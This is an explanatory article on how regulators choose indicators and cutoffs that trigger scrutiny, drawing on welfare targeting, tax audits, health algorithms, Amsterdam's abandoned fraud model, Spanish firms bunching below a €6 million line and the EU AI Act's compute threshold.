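# How Regulators Choose the Indicators That Trigger Scrutiny, and Whether the Evaluated Party Can Shape Them

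## What a trigger for scrutiny is and how its errors are counted

A trigger for scrutiny is a rule that starts an examination, a duty or a benefit when an observable quantity passes a set value. Tax authorities, welfare ministries, bank supervisors and, more recently, regulators of artificial intelligence use such rules because they don't have time to examine everyone closely. They first check something easy to observe, then closely examine the cases that this check picks out.

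The target is what the agency cares about but cannot easily observe. The indicator, or proxy, is the observable quantity that stands in for it. The trigger is the rule, and the cutoff is the indicator value at which the rule applies. A welfare agency whose target is poverty may score each household on visible traits such as housing and assets (a proxy means test) and admit those whose score falls below a cutoff. The European Union's AI Act has a much vaguer target, the potential of an AI model to do harm on a large scale. Its main indicator is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The Act by default classes a model as posing systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

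Both rules set a sharp cutoff on something that varies continuously. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem with thresholds: most risks vary continuously, and a threshold has to be based on something measurable even when the risk itself can't be measured. The report accepts thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It is less favorable to training compute, and concludes that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply and identifies the developers that warrant a closer look.

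### Counting the two errors

Suppose a district has 1,000 households, of which 200 are poor. The agency scores every household and admits the 200 with the lowest scores. Of those, 120 are poor and 80 are not.

Exclusion error is the share of true cases that the trigger misses. Here the agency has missed 80 of the 200 poor households, so exclusion error is 40%. Inclusion error is the share of those selected who are not true cases, and that is 80 of 200, again 40%. The figures match only because the agency admitted exactly as many households as there are poor ones, so that every household it wrongly let in took the place of one it wrongly left out. If the agency moves the cutoff, they come apart:

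| Households admitted | Poor among them | Poor households missed | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 125 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| 300 | 150 | 50 | 25% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but any informative score should show a similar pattern. The first hundred households contain 75 poor ones, the next hundred 45, and the hundred after that 30. Each time the agency loosens the cutoff, it reaches more poor households but also adds more households that are not poor than it did the time before. Moving the cutoff therefore lowers one error only by raising the other. To lower both, the agency needs a better indicator. If 150 of the 200 households it admitted were poor, both errors would fall to 25%.

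The same trade-off occurs in real programmes. An IMF article (2017) on several African countries reported that proxy means tests could at least halve inclusion error in most of the cases studied, but in doing so excluded many poor people. According to the article, this exclusion should worry policymakers who aim to reduce poverty.

The budget also affects whether there is a trade-off between the two errors. The World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (2022) considers a programme too small to cover all the poor. Each non-poor household enrolled takes money that could have gone to a poor one, so reducing inclusion error also reduces exclusion error. The trade-off in the table appears when the number of places can change with the cutoff.

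Published error rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. The 80 wrongly admitted households are 40% of the 200 households admitted but 10% of the 800 non-poor households in the district, so the same test could be reported with either error rate.

In this example, selection alone decided who got the benefit, so the 80 non-poor households received it. Errors have different consequences when selection only leads to an examination. Suppose the agency uses the score to decide whom to visit, each visit costs $50, and an investigator can reliably tell who is poor. Visiting everyone would cost $50,000. Visiting the 300 lowest-scoring households would cost $15,000 and screen out the 150 that are not poor. But the 50 poor households above the cutoff would get no visit, and no later step would correct their exclusion. In a two-stage system, an inclusion error wastes some of an examiner's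 time, while an exclusion error is usually final. This is a reason to set the first-stage cutoff as loosely as the examination budget allows.

### Why the incentives reverse

All of these calculations treat the indicator as fixed while the agency measures it. But people respond to rules, and how they respond depends on what selection brings them. A welfare applicant wants to be selected, while a firm facing an audit wants to avoid selection.

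Take the middle row of the table again, and let 20 better-off households hide a motorbike before the enumerator calls, so that their scores drop below the cutoff. If the agency admits everyone below that line, it now admits 220 households, of which 100 are not poor. Inclusion error rises from 40% to 45% and exclusion error does not move. (With only 200 places, the newcomers would push others out, some of them poor.)

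The same numbers could describe 1,000 firms, 200 of which evade tax, and an audit rule that selects 200 firms and catches 120 evaders. Suppose twenty of those 120 evaders learn which figure on the return triggers an audit and reduce it. The authority then audits 180 firms and catches 100 evaders, so exclusion error rises from 40% to 50%.

The damage is also harder to see in the audit case. A household that got into a welfare programme by hiding its assets is on the rolls, where a later check can find it, while an evader who got under the cutoff is one of 820 firms that are not audited. The tax authority can calculate its inclusion error from its own audit files, but to measure its exclusion error it must audit some firms that the rule did not select.

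Most regulatory triggers resemble the audit. American law subjects banks with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets to heightened scrutiny by the Federal Reserve, and it exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain recordkeeping duties. Bommasani and colleagues give both as ordinary examples of thresholds, and a firm near either one has a reason to stay below it. Developers have the same reason to stay below the compute cutoff in the AI Act.

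### Gaming, improvement, capture and honest error

An indicator can go wrong, or simply change, for several reasons that call for different remedies. Gaming changes the indicator without changing the target, while real improvement changes both. The two can look identical from outside, as Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) show in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. In their example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants find out and contribute more. Whether this is gaming or improvement depends on the direction of cause and effect. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, the applicants have improved. If good engineers merely happen to write more of it, the extra contributions raise the applicants' scores without improving their skill.

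Their formal definition follows this idea. Write Y for the target and f for the decision rule. Each person changes his or her features in whatever way gives the largest benefit after subtracting the cost of the change. The improvement that the rule brings about is

I(f) = average Y after people have responded to f − average Y before.

When I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, in their terms, it encourages gaming. Since I(f) is an average, many parties may still game a rule with a positive value.

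Miller and colleagues find that a rule that scores only an effect of the target can still produce improvement, provided people find it easier to change the cause along with the effect than to change the effect alone. An agency choosing which features to score therefore has to consider how hard they are to change as much as whether they cause the target. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the data, which is discouraging for an agency that has only correlations.

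Even an evaluator who knows which moves each party can make may struggle to find the best rule. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) considers a lender whose applicants can take some steps that raise only their apparent creditworthiness and others that also raise their actual creditworthiness. The lender wants to approve as many good loans as possible and no bad ones. The best rule can be found efficiently when applicants choose among discrete options. In the full linear version of the model, finding it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

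According to the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), an agency should expect gaming mostly near the cutoff. People close to it choose manipulation, which takes little effort but might fail, over improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work. Those further away may choose to improve if the effort is low enough. When improvement takes a great deal of effort, everyone who responds at all manipulates. The model assumes idealised agents who weigh effort and odds correctly, so an agency can use it to decide where to look for gaming, but it cannot prove anything about an actual programme.

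The word "improvement" fits responses to tax audits better than responses to welfare eligibility rules. A firm that really stops evading tax to avoid an audit has done what the authority wanted. When a household really earns less to qualify for a benefit, the target changes along with the indicator, but in a way nobody wanted. Miller and colleagues caution that "gaming" usually reflects the viewpoint of whoever operates the system, and that other scholars have argued people may have legitimate reasons to take some control over a rule used to judge them.

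In capture, by contrast, those who run or influence an evaluation system use it for their own ends. Suppose a mayor has the welfare scores of households in a contested neighbourhood lowered before an election. The households have done nothing and may not know about it. Stricter questions for applicants would not help, because the false entries come from the town hall.

Honest mistakes in measurement can cause targeting errors. *A very poor means test?*, a research note from the French development-economics centre CERDI, examines mistakes in household consumption surveys. With the poverty line fixed at $1.25 a day, those mistakes raised the incidence of targeting errors by 10 to 34 per cent. With the poor defined by rank instead, for instance as the poorest 30 per cent, the effect was small and statistically insignificant, since the mistakes did little to change the order of households. The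 survey mistakes were not random, so a lopsided pattern of errors does not by itself prove bad faith.

The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food-aid agency, recommends that an agency looking for the cause of its errors ask whether staff applied the criteria correctly. If a household met the criteria but got no help, the error is in implementation and may be due to carelessness or capture. If staff applied the criteria correctly and needy people still went without help, the criteria are at fault. This check requires data on a sample of households outside the programme, as well as on those inside it.

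### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law at a conference in Australia in 1975. It holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. In the same decade, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, similarly argued that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor.

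Goodhart's law originally had a narrower meaning than it does now. Goodhart recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that his work at the Bank had found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, though it held up for a narrower one. Goodhart attributes the breakdown largely to banks, now free to compete, bidding for deposits with much more attractive interest rates. He noticed that in other developed countries, too, the measure that broke down most emphatically was almost always the one the central bank had picked, and he made the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote".

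None of these banks had to falsify a figure. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that people have since interpreted it more widely. Campbell was thinking of something closer to cheating, such as police departments that left complaints unrecorded because their superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. He thought this was hard to check because nobody outside the police kept a record of the complaints.

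### Six powers over an indicator

How far an evaluated party can shape its own evaluation depends on which of six powers over the indicator it holds. Different people can hold these powers.

1. Choosing the indicator. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish properties of the developer (such as head count), of the cost of training, of the model's performance in tests, and of its impact (such as the number of users). Each choice brings different companies into view.
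2. Setting the cutoff. The EU put its compute line at 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order, since rescinded, put its own at 10^26, ten times as high.
3. Producing the underlying quantity. A household decides whether to buy a motorbike, and a developer decides how much compute goes into a training run. This power almost always rests with the evaluated party.
4. Measuring it. An enumerator may inspect the house, or simply write down what the owner tells him. Outsiders may be able to repeat a test of a model's dangerous abilities, but the size of its training data may be impossible for them to observe.
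5. Reporting it. An AI rule in New York left each firm to determine for itself whether the rule covered it. Bommasani and colleagues cite the outcome, widespread "null compliance", as a warning.
6. Revising the rule. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace the metric altogether as well as update the number. The AI Act goes some way towards this: a scientific panel can issue an alert about a model that falls below every numerical line.

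## Choosing an indicator and testing whether it tracks the target

An agency can do little in later steps to make up for a badly chosen indicator. It can move the cutoff, but that only trades missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse.

A careful agency would choose an indicator in four steps. First, it defines the target in terms that someone with enough time and money could check. Second, it lists observable quantities that might stand in for the target. Third, it estimates how well each candidate predicts the target in a sample of cases where it knows both. Fourth, it considers what the data cost, how old they will be when the agency uses them, whether an outsider can verify them, and how easily the evaluated party can change them. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommend that AI rules start with a clear statement of the desired policy outcome to guide the design of the threshold.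 The health and tax cases below both went wrong, or at least had unexpected results, at the first step.

Income is the natural indicator for a welfare ministry. *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) explains that many poorer countries can't use it because much of the population works in farming or informal jobs and has no income records to check. A ministry can instead ask communities to name their own poor, make applying so tedious that better-off people don't bother, or use a proxy means test, as governments do in countries as different as Jamaica, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and Indonesia.

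### Building a proxy means test

A proxy means test needs two sets of data. The first is a sample survey in which enumerators spend enough time with each household to add up what it consumes. They also record traits that are easy to see or ask about, such as floor material, household size and whether the household owns a motorbike. The second is a census or register that holds only the traits, for every household that might qualify. A regression on the survey data gives the weights that best predict consumption from the traits. The agency then applies those weights to predict the consumption of each household in the census or register.

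The regression usually predicts the logarithm of consumption, so each weight works as a percentage change. Here is one household's score, with invented weights:

| Trait | Weight | This household | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 4.00 | | 4.00 |
| Household members | −0.10 each | 6 | −0.60 |
| Cement floor | +0.25 | no | 0 |
| Refrigerator | +0.35 | no | 0 |
| Motorbike | +0.30 | yes | +0.30 |
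| Schooling of household head | +0.04 per year | 5 years | +0.20 |
| Score | | | 3.90 |

Since e^3.90 is about 49, the formula predicts consumption of $49 per person a month. If the programme admits only households with predicted consumption below $45, it rejects this one. Suppose the household's members actually live on $38 each a month and bought the motorbike when they were better off. Rejecting them is then an exclusion error, even though every answer on the form is true and the arithmetic is correct. If the enumerator had not seen the motorbike, the score would have been 3.60, which predicts consumption of about $37, and the programme would have admitted the household.

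The motorbike's weight of 0.30 means that households with a motorbike consume about 35% more than otherwise similar households without one. The regression doesn't establish that a motorbike makes anyone richer, but prediction doesn't require that as long as nobody changes their behaviour because of the score.

Indonesia runs such a test on a large scale. It has carried out a targeting census about every three years since 2005. In mid-2015, enumerators visited 25 million households, home to about 92 million people, with a three-page form covering housing, household members and assets. Officials had already removed richer households from the list, using earlier scores and community judgement among other methods, so the visits reached only about 40% of the population. Any poor household removed at this stage did not get a score.

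The Indonesian case also illustrates the fourth step. The method's main attraction is that a short visit costs far less than a full consumption survey. One weakness is timing, because the government didn't use the 2015 answers to allocate benefits until January 2017. A family that lost its livelihood in 2016 would still have looked as it did the year before. Some traits are also easier to verify than others. An enumerator can see the roof but has to take the household's word for how many SIM cards it uses. The government keeps the formula opaque to discourage manipulation, but a household can still hide a television under a cloth. Banerjee and colleagues found that asking about flat-screen televisions in the census led households to report fewer of them later, with no detectable fall in actual sales.

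### How many poor households a score misses

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, assessed several versions of the method with data from nine African countries. In the widely used version, a regression for log consumption sets the weights, and the agency applies the score out of sample, to households not used in the regression. Testing out of sample matters because any formula looks better on the data that produced it. As in the IMF article, the standard scores excluded non-poor households but also many poor ones, which reduced the effect on poverty. Methods that focus on the poor, such as quantile regression, generally did better.

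Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Statisticians summarise how well a regression fits by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains. Write y for a household's log consumption, ŷ for the prediction and μ for the average of y. In an ordinary regression, households with a given y receive, on average, roughly the prediction

average ŷ = μ + R² × (y − μ).

If R² is 0.5, a household's predicted consumption is on average half as far from the mean as its true consumption. Suppose typical consumption in the district is $60 per person. Households that live on $38 then get an average prediction of about $49, which is above the $45 line. Ordinary regression tends to overestimate the consumption of poor households and underestimate that of rich ones, so the excluded household in the example was not especially unlucky. Quantile regression can fit the formula to poorer households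 instead of the average one. It does this by estimating a lower point in the distribution, such as the consumption level that separates the poorest fifth of households with the same traits from the rest.

An agency can get around the overestimate by admitting a fixed number of the lowest-scoring households, whatever dollar amount their scores correspond to, but it will still rank many households wrongly. The next table shows what happens in the earlier district of 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, when the agency admits the 200 with the lowest scores. The calculation assumes that log consumption and the score both follow a bell curve.

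| R² of the formula | Poor households reached | Exclusion and inclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 40 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 93 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 114 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 149 | 26% |

Even a formula that explains four-fifths of the variation in consumption misses about a quarter of the poor. This calculation assumes a bell curve, which real distributions won't match exactly, but it shows roughly how accurate a prediction must be for the errors to be small.

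The case for such scores is that they reach more poor households than the lottery in the first row, and a country without income records has only rough methods to choose from. For the same number of places, a formula with an R² of 0.5 reaches nearly three times as many poor households as a lottery. Some of the measured error can also come from mistakes in the consumption survey rather than from the formula, as in the CERDI research note.

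These are good reasons to prefer a score to a lottery, but weaker reasons to use the score alone, because the agency can know in advance that the formula will exclude a large share of the poor, and roughly how large. The agency therefore has reason to give households another way to qualify, such as an appeal or a home visit.

### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

A proxy means test predicts consumption, which is a reasonable definition of the living standards it targets. Other systems accurately predict an outcome that is convenient but wrong for their purpose.

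American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients for "high-risk care management", which provides extra nurses and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, drawing on the scores and subsequent health records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the hospital's programme, and a score above the 55th sent the case to the patient's doctor for consideration.

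The indicator was two steps away from the target. The programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. The manufacturer then used total medical spending in the following year, which insurance claims record well, as a proxy for need.

The algorithm treated Black and White patients alike when judged by spending, since patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, but it also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so its comparison could not show that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

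Obermeyer and colleagues compared the score with patients' health instead. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race, but an accurate prediction of spending reproduces racial gaps in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year, probably because of barriers to getting care and differences in how doctors and Black patients interact.

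To measure the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until White and Black patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could match this simulation, because it used health outcomes that nobody knows at the time of scoring.

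A second experiment is closer to the choice that a developer actually faces. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome to predict, and tested each on patients that they had kept out of the training. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who are Black |
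|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the outcome it was built for, but none does badly on the others. The last column of figures nearly doubles from top to bottom, so the choice matters more than it would appear from the first two columns alone.

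In a second stage, doctors at the hospital considered the referred patients individually, but this corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that kept the number enrolled from each score band but picked the patients at random. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

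The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering nearly 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new outcome that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same data, predictors and training procedure. The new outcome is still a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of recorded conditions may understate need among those with the worst access to care.

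### What a tax-audit model looks for

The health algorithm's manufacturer appears to have chosen to predict cost without anticipating the consequences. In tax enforcement, the choice of what to predict is openly a policy decision. A taxpayer may hide income or claim credits they aren't entitled to, and the tax authority has to decide which it most wants to find.

A tax authority cannot learn from its ordinary audit files what its selection rule missed. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) therefore used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does these audits for research, and its examiners check almost every line of the return. The researchers also had data on about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated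 it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range that should contain the true racial disparity.

The researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. An important part of the gap came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Claimants face more audits than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. That explains only part of the gap, because even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Differences in under-reported tax did not account for this disparity among claimants. When the researchers divided claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had under-reported, Black claimants had the higher audit rate in every group.

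Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits to simulate models with different aims. A model designed to find overclaimed refundable credits (credits the government pays even when they exceed the tax due) selects Black claimants at higher rates than others, whereas one designed to find the most under-reported tax from any source selects them at lower rates. The IRS says publicly that the model behind its main programme for auditing claimants is designed to find overclaimed credits.

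The two aims select different people because the largest sums involve a different kind of error. Some claimants have substantial business income but report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. Those who under-report the most are disproportionately not Black, and a model focused on credits ranks them low because much of what they owe is tax on the unreported income. Black claimants' returns appear more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, and these errors directly produce overclaimed credits.

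An authority might still prefer to look for overclaimed credits because it is cheaper. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by post, at a much lower cost than audits in person. According to the simulations, targeting total under-reported tax while auditing the same number of claimants would uncover more noncompliance, but it would require more audits of business income and cost more per audit. This trade-off belongs in the fourth step, where the agency can compare the saving with the tax it fails to find. If the agency builds the saving into the definition of the target, a test against that target will show the model working well despite the tax it misses.

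The simulations can establish only so much, because the IRS keeps the details of its selection process confidential and the researchers could publish results only for their own models. The observed gap is also larger than differences in overclaiming would imply, which suggests a further problem in the prediction itself. Elzayn and colleagues found suggestive evidence that some of the available data, such as proxies for who has custody of a child, predict less well for some groups than for others.

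### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam set out to check for this kind of error before relying on a model. Its Smart Check system was meant to help staff decide whether a welfare application needed investigation, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. The city had good reason to be careful. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that an algorithm had played a leading role in a national childcare-benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned. In Rotterdam, a different model had ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* reports that the city wanted to develop a fair model without secrecy.

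The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025. In response to a public records request, the city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center, which republished the story. The city revised the model after early tests showed biased results. In *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a second-hand account, the technology speaker Mark says that the model used 15 criteria the city considered non-sensitive, that its first version unfairly singled out migrants and men, and that the developers tried to correct this by reweighting the data. Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training, so that the model no longer learns the original imbalance.

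The city then ran the revised model on live applications. Some biases remained in this pilot, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's project summary. The city concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective and abandoned it. The official register gives September 2023 as the end date.

Correcting a model's bias against men can create a bias against women. If the model flags the same number of people as before, fewer flags for one group mean more for everyone else, and a correction tuned on old cases may overshoot on new ones. The published accounts do not establish that either explains the bias in Amsterdam, but they do show that passing a test on historical data did not guarantee fair results with new applicants, which is a reason to run a pilot before using a model across a whole city.

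Amsterdam's failure is also unusually well documented because the city kept checking its model for bias. Rotterdam told the journalists it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

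## Setting the cutoff and detecting firms that stay just below it

After choosing an indicator, an agency must decide what value triggers scrutiny. Most agencies set a single cutoff. A firm can then tell from one figure in its accounts whether the rule applies to it, an official can check that figure in minutes, and a court can settle a dispute without deciding how risky the firm is. The agency can also predict its workload by counting the firms above the cutoff.

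That workload will grow if the line is a fixed sum of money. In 1995 Spain's tax authority set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual operating revenue. The line stayed fixed while the economy grew, and the number of firms above it rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007 (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015, *Under the Radar*). The unit's staff numbers stagnated. An agency that wants to examine a steady share of firms has to raise such a line regularly or hire more examiners.

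### Sharp lines and their alternatives

A sharp line also makes a small change in the indicator very valuable. Suppose firms with revenue above $10 million must undergo a review that costs them $40,000 a year. A firm heading for $10.02 million can avoid the whole cost by trimming its revenue by $20,000, on paper or in fact. The table compares what the same trim is worth under other designs, again with invented figures:

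| Design | What the firm saves by trimming $20,000 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One line at $10 million | $40,000 | Large reward for a small change |
| Lines at $8, $9, $10 and $11 million, each adding $10,000 | $10,000 | Four places to stay below instead of one |
| Cost rises evenly from zero at $8 million to $40,000 at $12 million | $200 | Many more firms have some duty to meet |
| One line at $10 million, applied to a three-year average | Nothing, unless it trims every year | Slow to cover a firm that grows fast |

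Increasing a duty gradually with the indicator removes most of the reward for reducing the indicator to stay below a cutoff, but this only works for duties that can vary by degree. A tax authority can raise the probability of an audit gradually with revenue, whereas a merger either needs clearance or doesn't.

An average protects mainly against short-lived manipulation. A firm that hides $20,000 every year gets under a three-year average as easily as under an annual line. Averages also delay scrutiny. A firm with revenue of $7 million, $9 million and then $13 million has an average of $9.7 million and stays outside the rule in its third year. Bommasani and colleagues also consider what they call determination time, because firms can prepare better if they know early that a rule will cover them, and some quantities can be measured only late.

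Agencies can also set different cutoffs for different kinds of firm. Under one American air-pollution programme that Bommasani and colleagues describe, a chemical plant needs a permit at 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, while facilities outside the listed categories need one only at 250 tons. The rule counts potential as well as actual emissions, so a year of low emissions alone would not take a plant below the cutoff.

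### Counting firms on each side of the line

If firms hold their revenue below a cutoff, there should be more firms than expected just under it and fewer just over it. Economists call the excess below the cutoff "bunching" and look for it with a density test.

The first step is to sort firms into bins of equal width, with the line falling exactly between two bins. Next, the analyst estimates how many firms each bin would hold without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the bins further away. The bins near the line have to stay out of this calculation, because the pile-up would otherwise pull the curve upwards. The third step is to subtract the expected number from the observed one. Here is the result for the invented $10 million line, in a stretch where the curve is flat at 120 firms per bin:

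| Revenue ($ million) | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 to 9.8 | 120 | 117 | −3 |
| 9.8 to 9.9 | 120 | 123 | +3 |
| 9.9 to 10.0 | 120 | 168 | +48 |
| 10.0 to 10.1 | 120 | 84 | −36 |
| 10.1 to 10.2 | 120 | 108 | −12 |
| 10.2 to 10.3 | 120 | 121 | +1 |

The bin just below the cutoff has 48 more firms than expected (40%), while the bin just above has 36 fewer (30%), which leaves 12 of the extra firms unexplained. The fourth step is to add higher bins, one at a time, until the total number of missing firms equals the excess. Here the two match at $10.2 million. This method assumes that the rule makes firms change their revenue but doesn't drive them out of business.

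The analyst must then check whether chance could have produced the pattern. If firms fall into bins independently, a count that should be 120 will typically be off by about 11, the square root of 120. An excess of 48 is more than four times that. Researchers also express the excess as a range of revenue. The curve predicts 48 firms in a $40,000 range, so the excess is as large as it would be if every firm within $40,000 above the cutoff, and no other firm, had moved below it.

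The counts don't show how the 48 extra firms ended up just below the cutoff. They would be the same whether those firms turned away customers, left invoices out of the books, pushed a December sale into January or moved part of the business into a second company. An auditor also can't tell which of the 168 firms are the extra ones, since 120 of them would have been in that bin anyway.

Firms may also cluster just below the line for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as rounded reporting or another law that uses the same line. Data from before the rule existed, or from a place with a different line, can help rule out both. The smooth curve used to estimate the expected numbers can also be distorted. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) studies a payroll tax and shows that a threshold that keeps firms from moving past it can distort the distribution far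 beyond the line. In that case, the rule also affects the bins used to draw the curve, so the expected numbers are wrong.

### Spanish firms below €6 million

The Spanish tax unit suits the test because little else changes at its cutoff. Firms on both sides face the same tax schedule and reporting requirements, but those above it face more auditors per taxpayer, and those auditors are better qualified and more experienced. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, whose working paper became a 2018 journal article, used 285,570 observations from the company accounts of firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They grouped them by revenue into bins about €60,000 wide.

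Firms bunched clearly below €6 million in reported revenue, both in the pooled data and in every year. The excess of firms below the line corresponds to an average cut in reported revenue of about €94,000, or 1.6%, counting the firms near the line that did not react. Among firms that did react, the estimated cut was between €276,000 and €520,000. These estimates imply that about two-thirds of the firms expected just above the line still reported revenue there, although reporting slightly less would have spared them the closer monitoring. Some may have stayed because hiding revenue takes effort, or because their owners were honest or not paying attention.

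To find out whether firms had really shrunk, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at what the firms spent on materials and wages as a share of reported revenue. A firm that sells €6.2 million of goods and spends €4.8 million on materials has a true materials ratio of 77%. If it reports only €5.95 million in sales but still reports all its purchases, the ratio rises to 81%. If many firms hide sales to stay under the cutoff, the average ratio should therefore rise just below it.

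Real shrinkage should do the opposite. In the researchers' model, a firm that cuts production to stay below €6 million is more productive than the firms that were already there, so it needs less material and labour for each euro of sales. A third possibility is that firms hide sales and also misstate their costs. Inflated purchases reduce both profit tax and value-added tax, while wages paid off the books reduce payroll tax. The model makes a different prediction for each:

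| How firms got below the line | Materials ratio on crossing the line | Wage ratio on crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| Produced less | Jumps up | Jumps up |
| Hid sales | Drops | Drops |
| Hid sales and misstated costs | Drops | Jumps up |
| Observed in Spain | Drops, from almost 80% to 78% | Jumps up, from 10% to 11% |

The pattern matches misreporting of both sales and costs. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez say that it does not identify a causal effect, only that real shrinkage alone can't explain it. Some firms may still have shrunk. The wage pattern could also arise if firms with many employees found it harder to hide revenue and so stayed above the cutoff. The researchers reject this explanation because firms in sectors with larger workforces did not bunch noticeably less, but comparing sectors can't rule out differences between firms within the same sector.

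In their comparison of sectors, bunching was strongest among firms that sell mainly to other businesses, such as metal and equipment manufacturers, and weakest among retailers, restaurants and hotels. The estimated average cut was €110,000 to €150,000 in several of the business-to-business sectors and €60,000 to €70,000 in the consumer sectors. Business customers record their purchases to claim tax credits, and auditors can compare those records with the seller's return. A diner paying cash leaves no such record, so restaurants have less reason to avoid the special unit if its auditors can't find much. Weaker bunching among restaurants therefore doesn't mean that they evade less tax. An agency that sees no bunching at its own cutoff should consider whether firms think the scrutiny is worth avoiding.

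Spanish firms did not bunch at a different threshold, below which they paid a lower rate of profit tax. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez take this as a sign that firms expected the extra monitoring to be costly. The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because the lower rate saved a firm at most about €4,500 a year at first and €6,000 later. According to the 2017 online appendix to *Under the Radar*, the rate was five percentage points below the standard one but applied only to about the first €90,000 of taxable profit, later €120,000.

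The authority's definition of a firm matters as much as the number it chose. The appendix also explains that the €6 million threshold applied to each legal entity, or to each group that filed its taxes together, but not to other corporate groups. An owner could therefore split a business in two and keep both halves below the threshold, and the Spanish tax agency has documented firms doing this.

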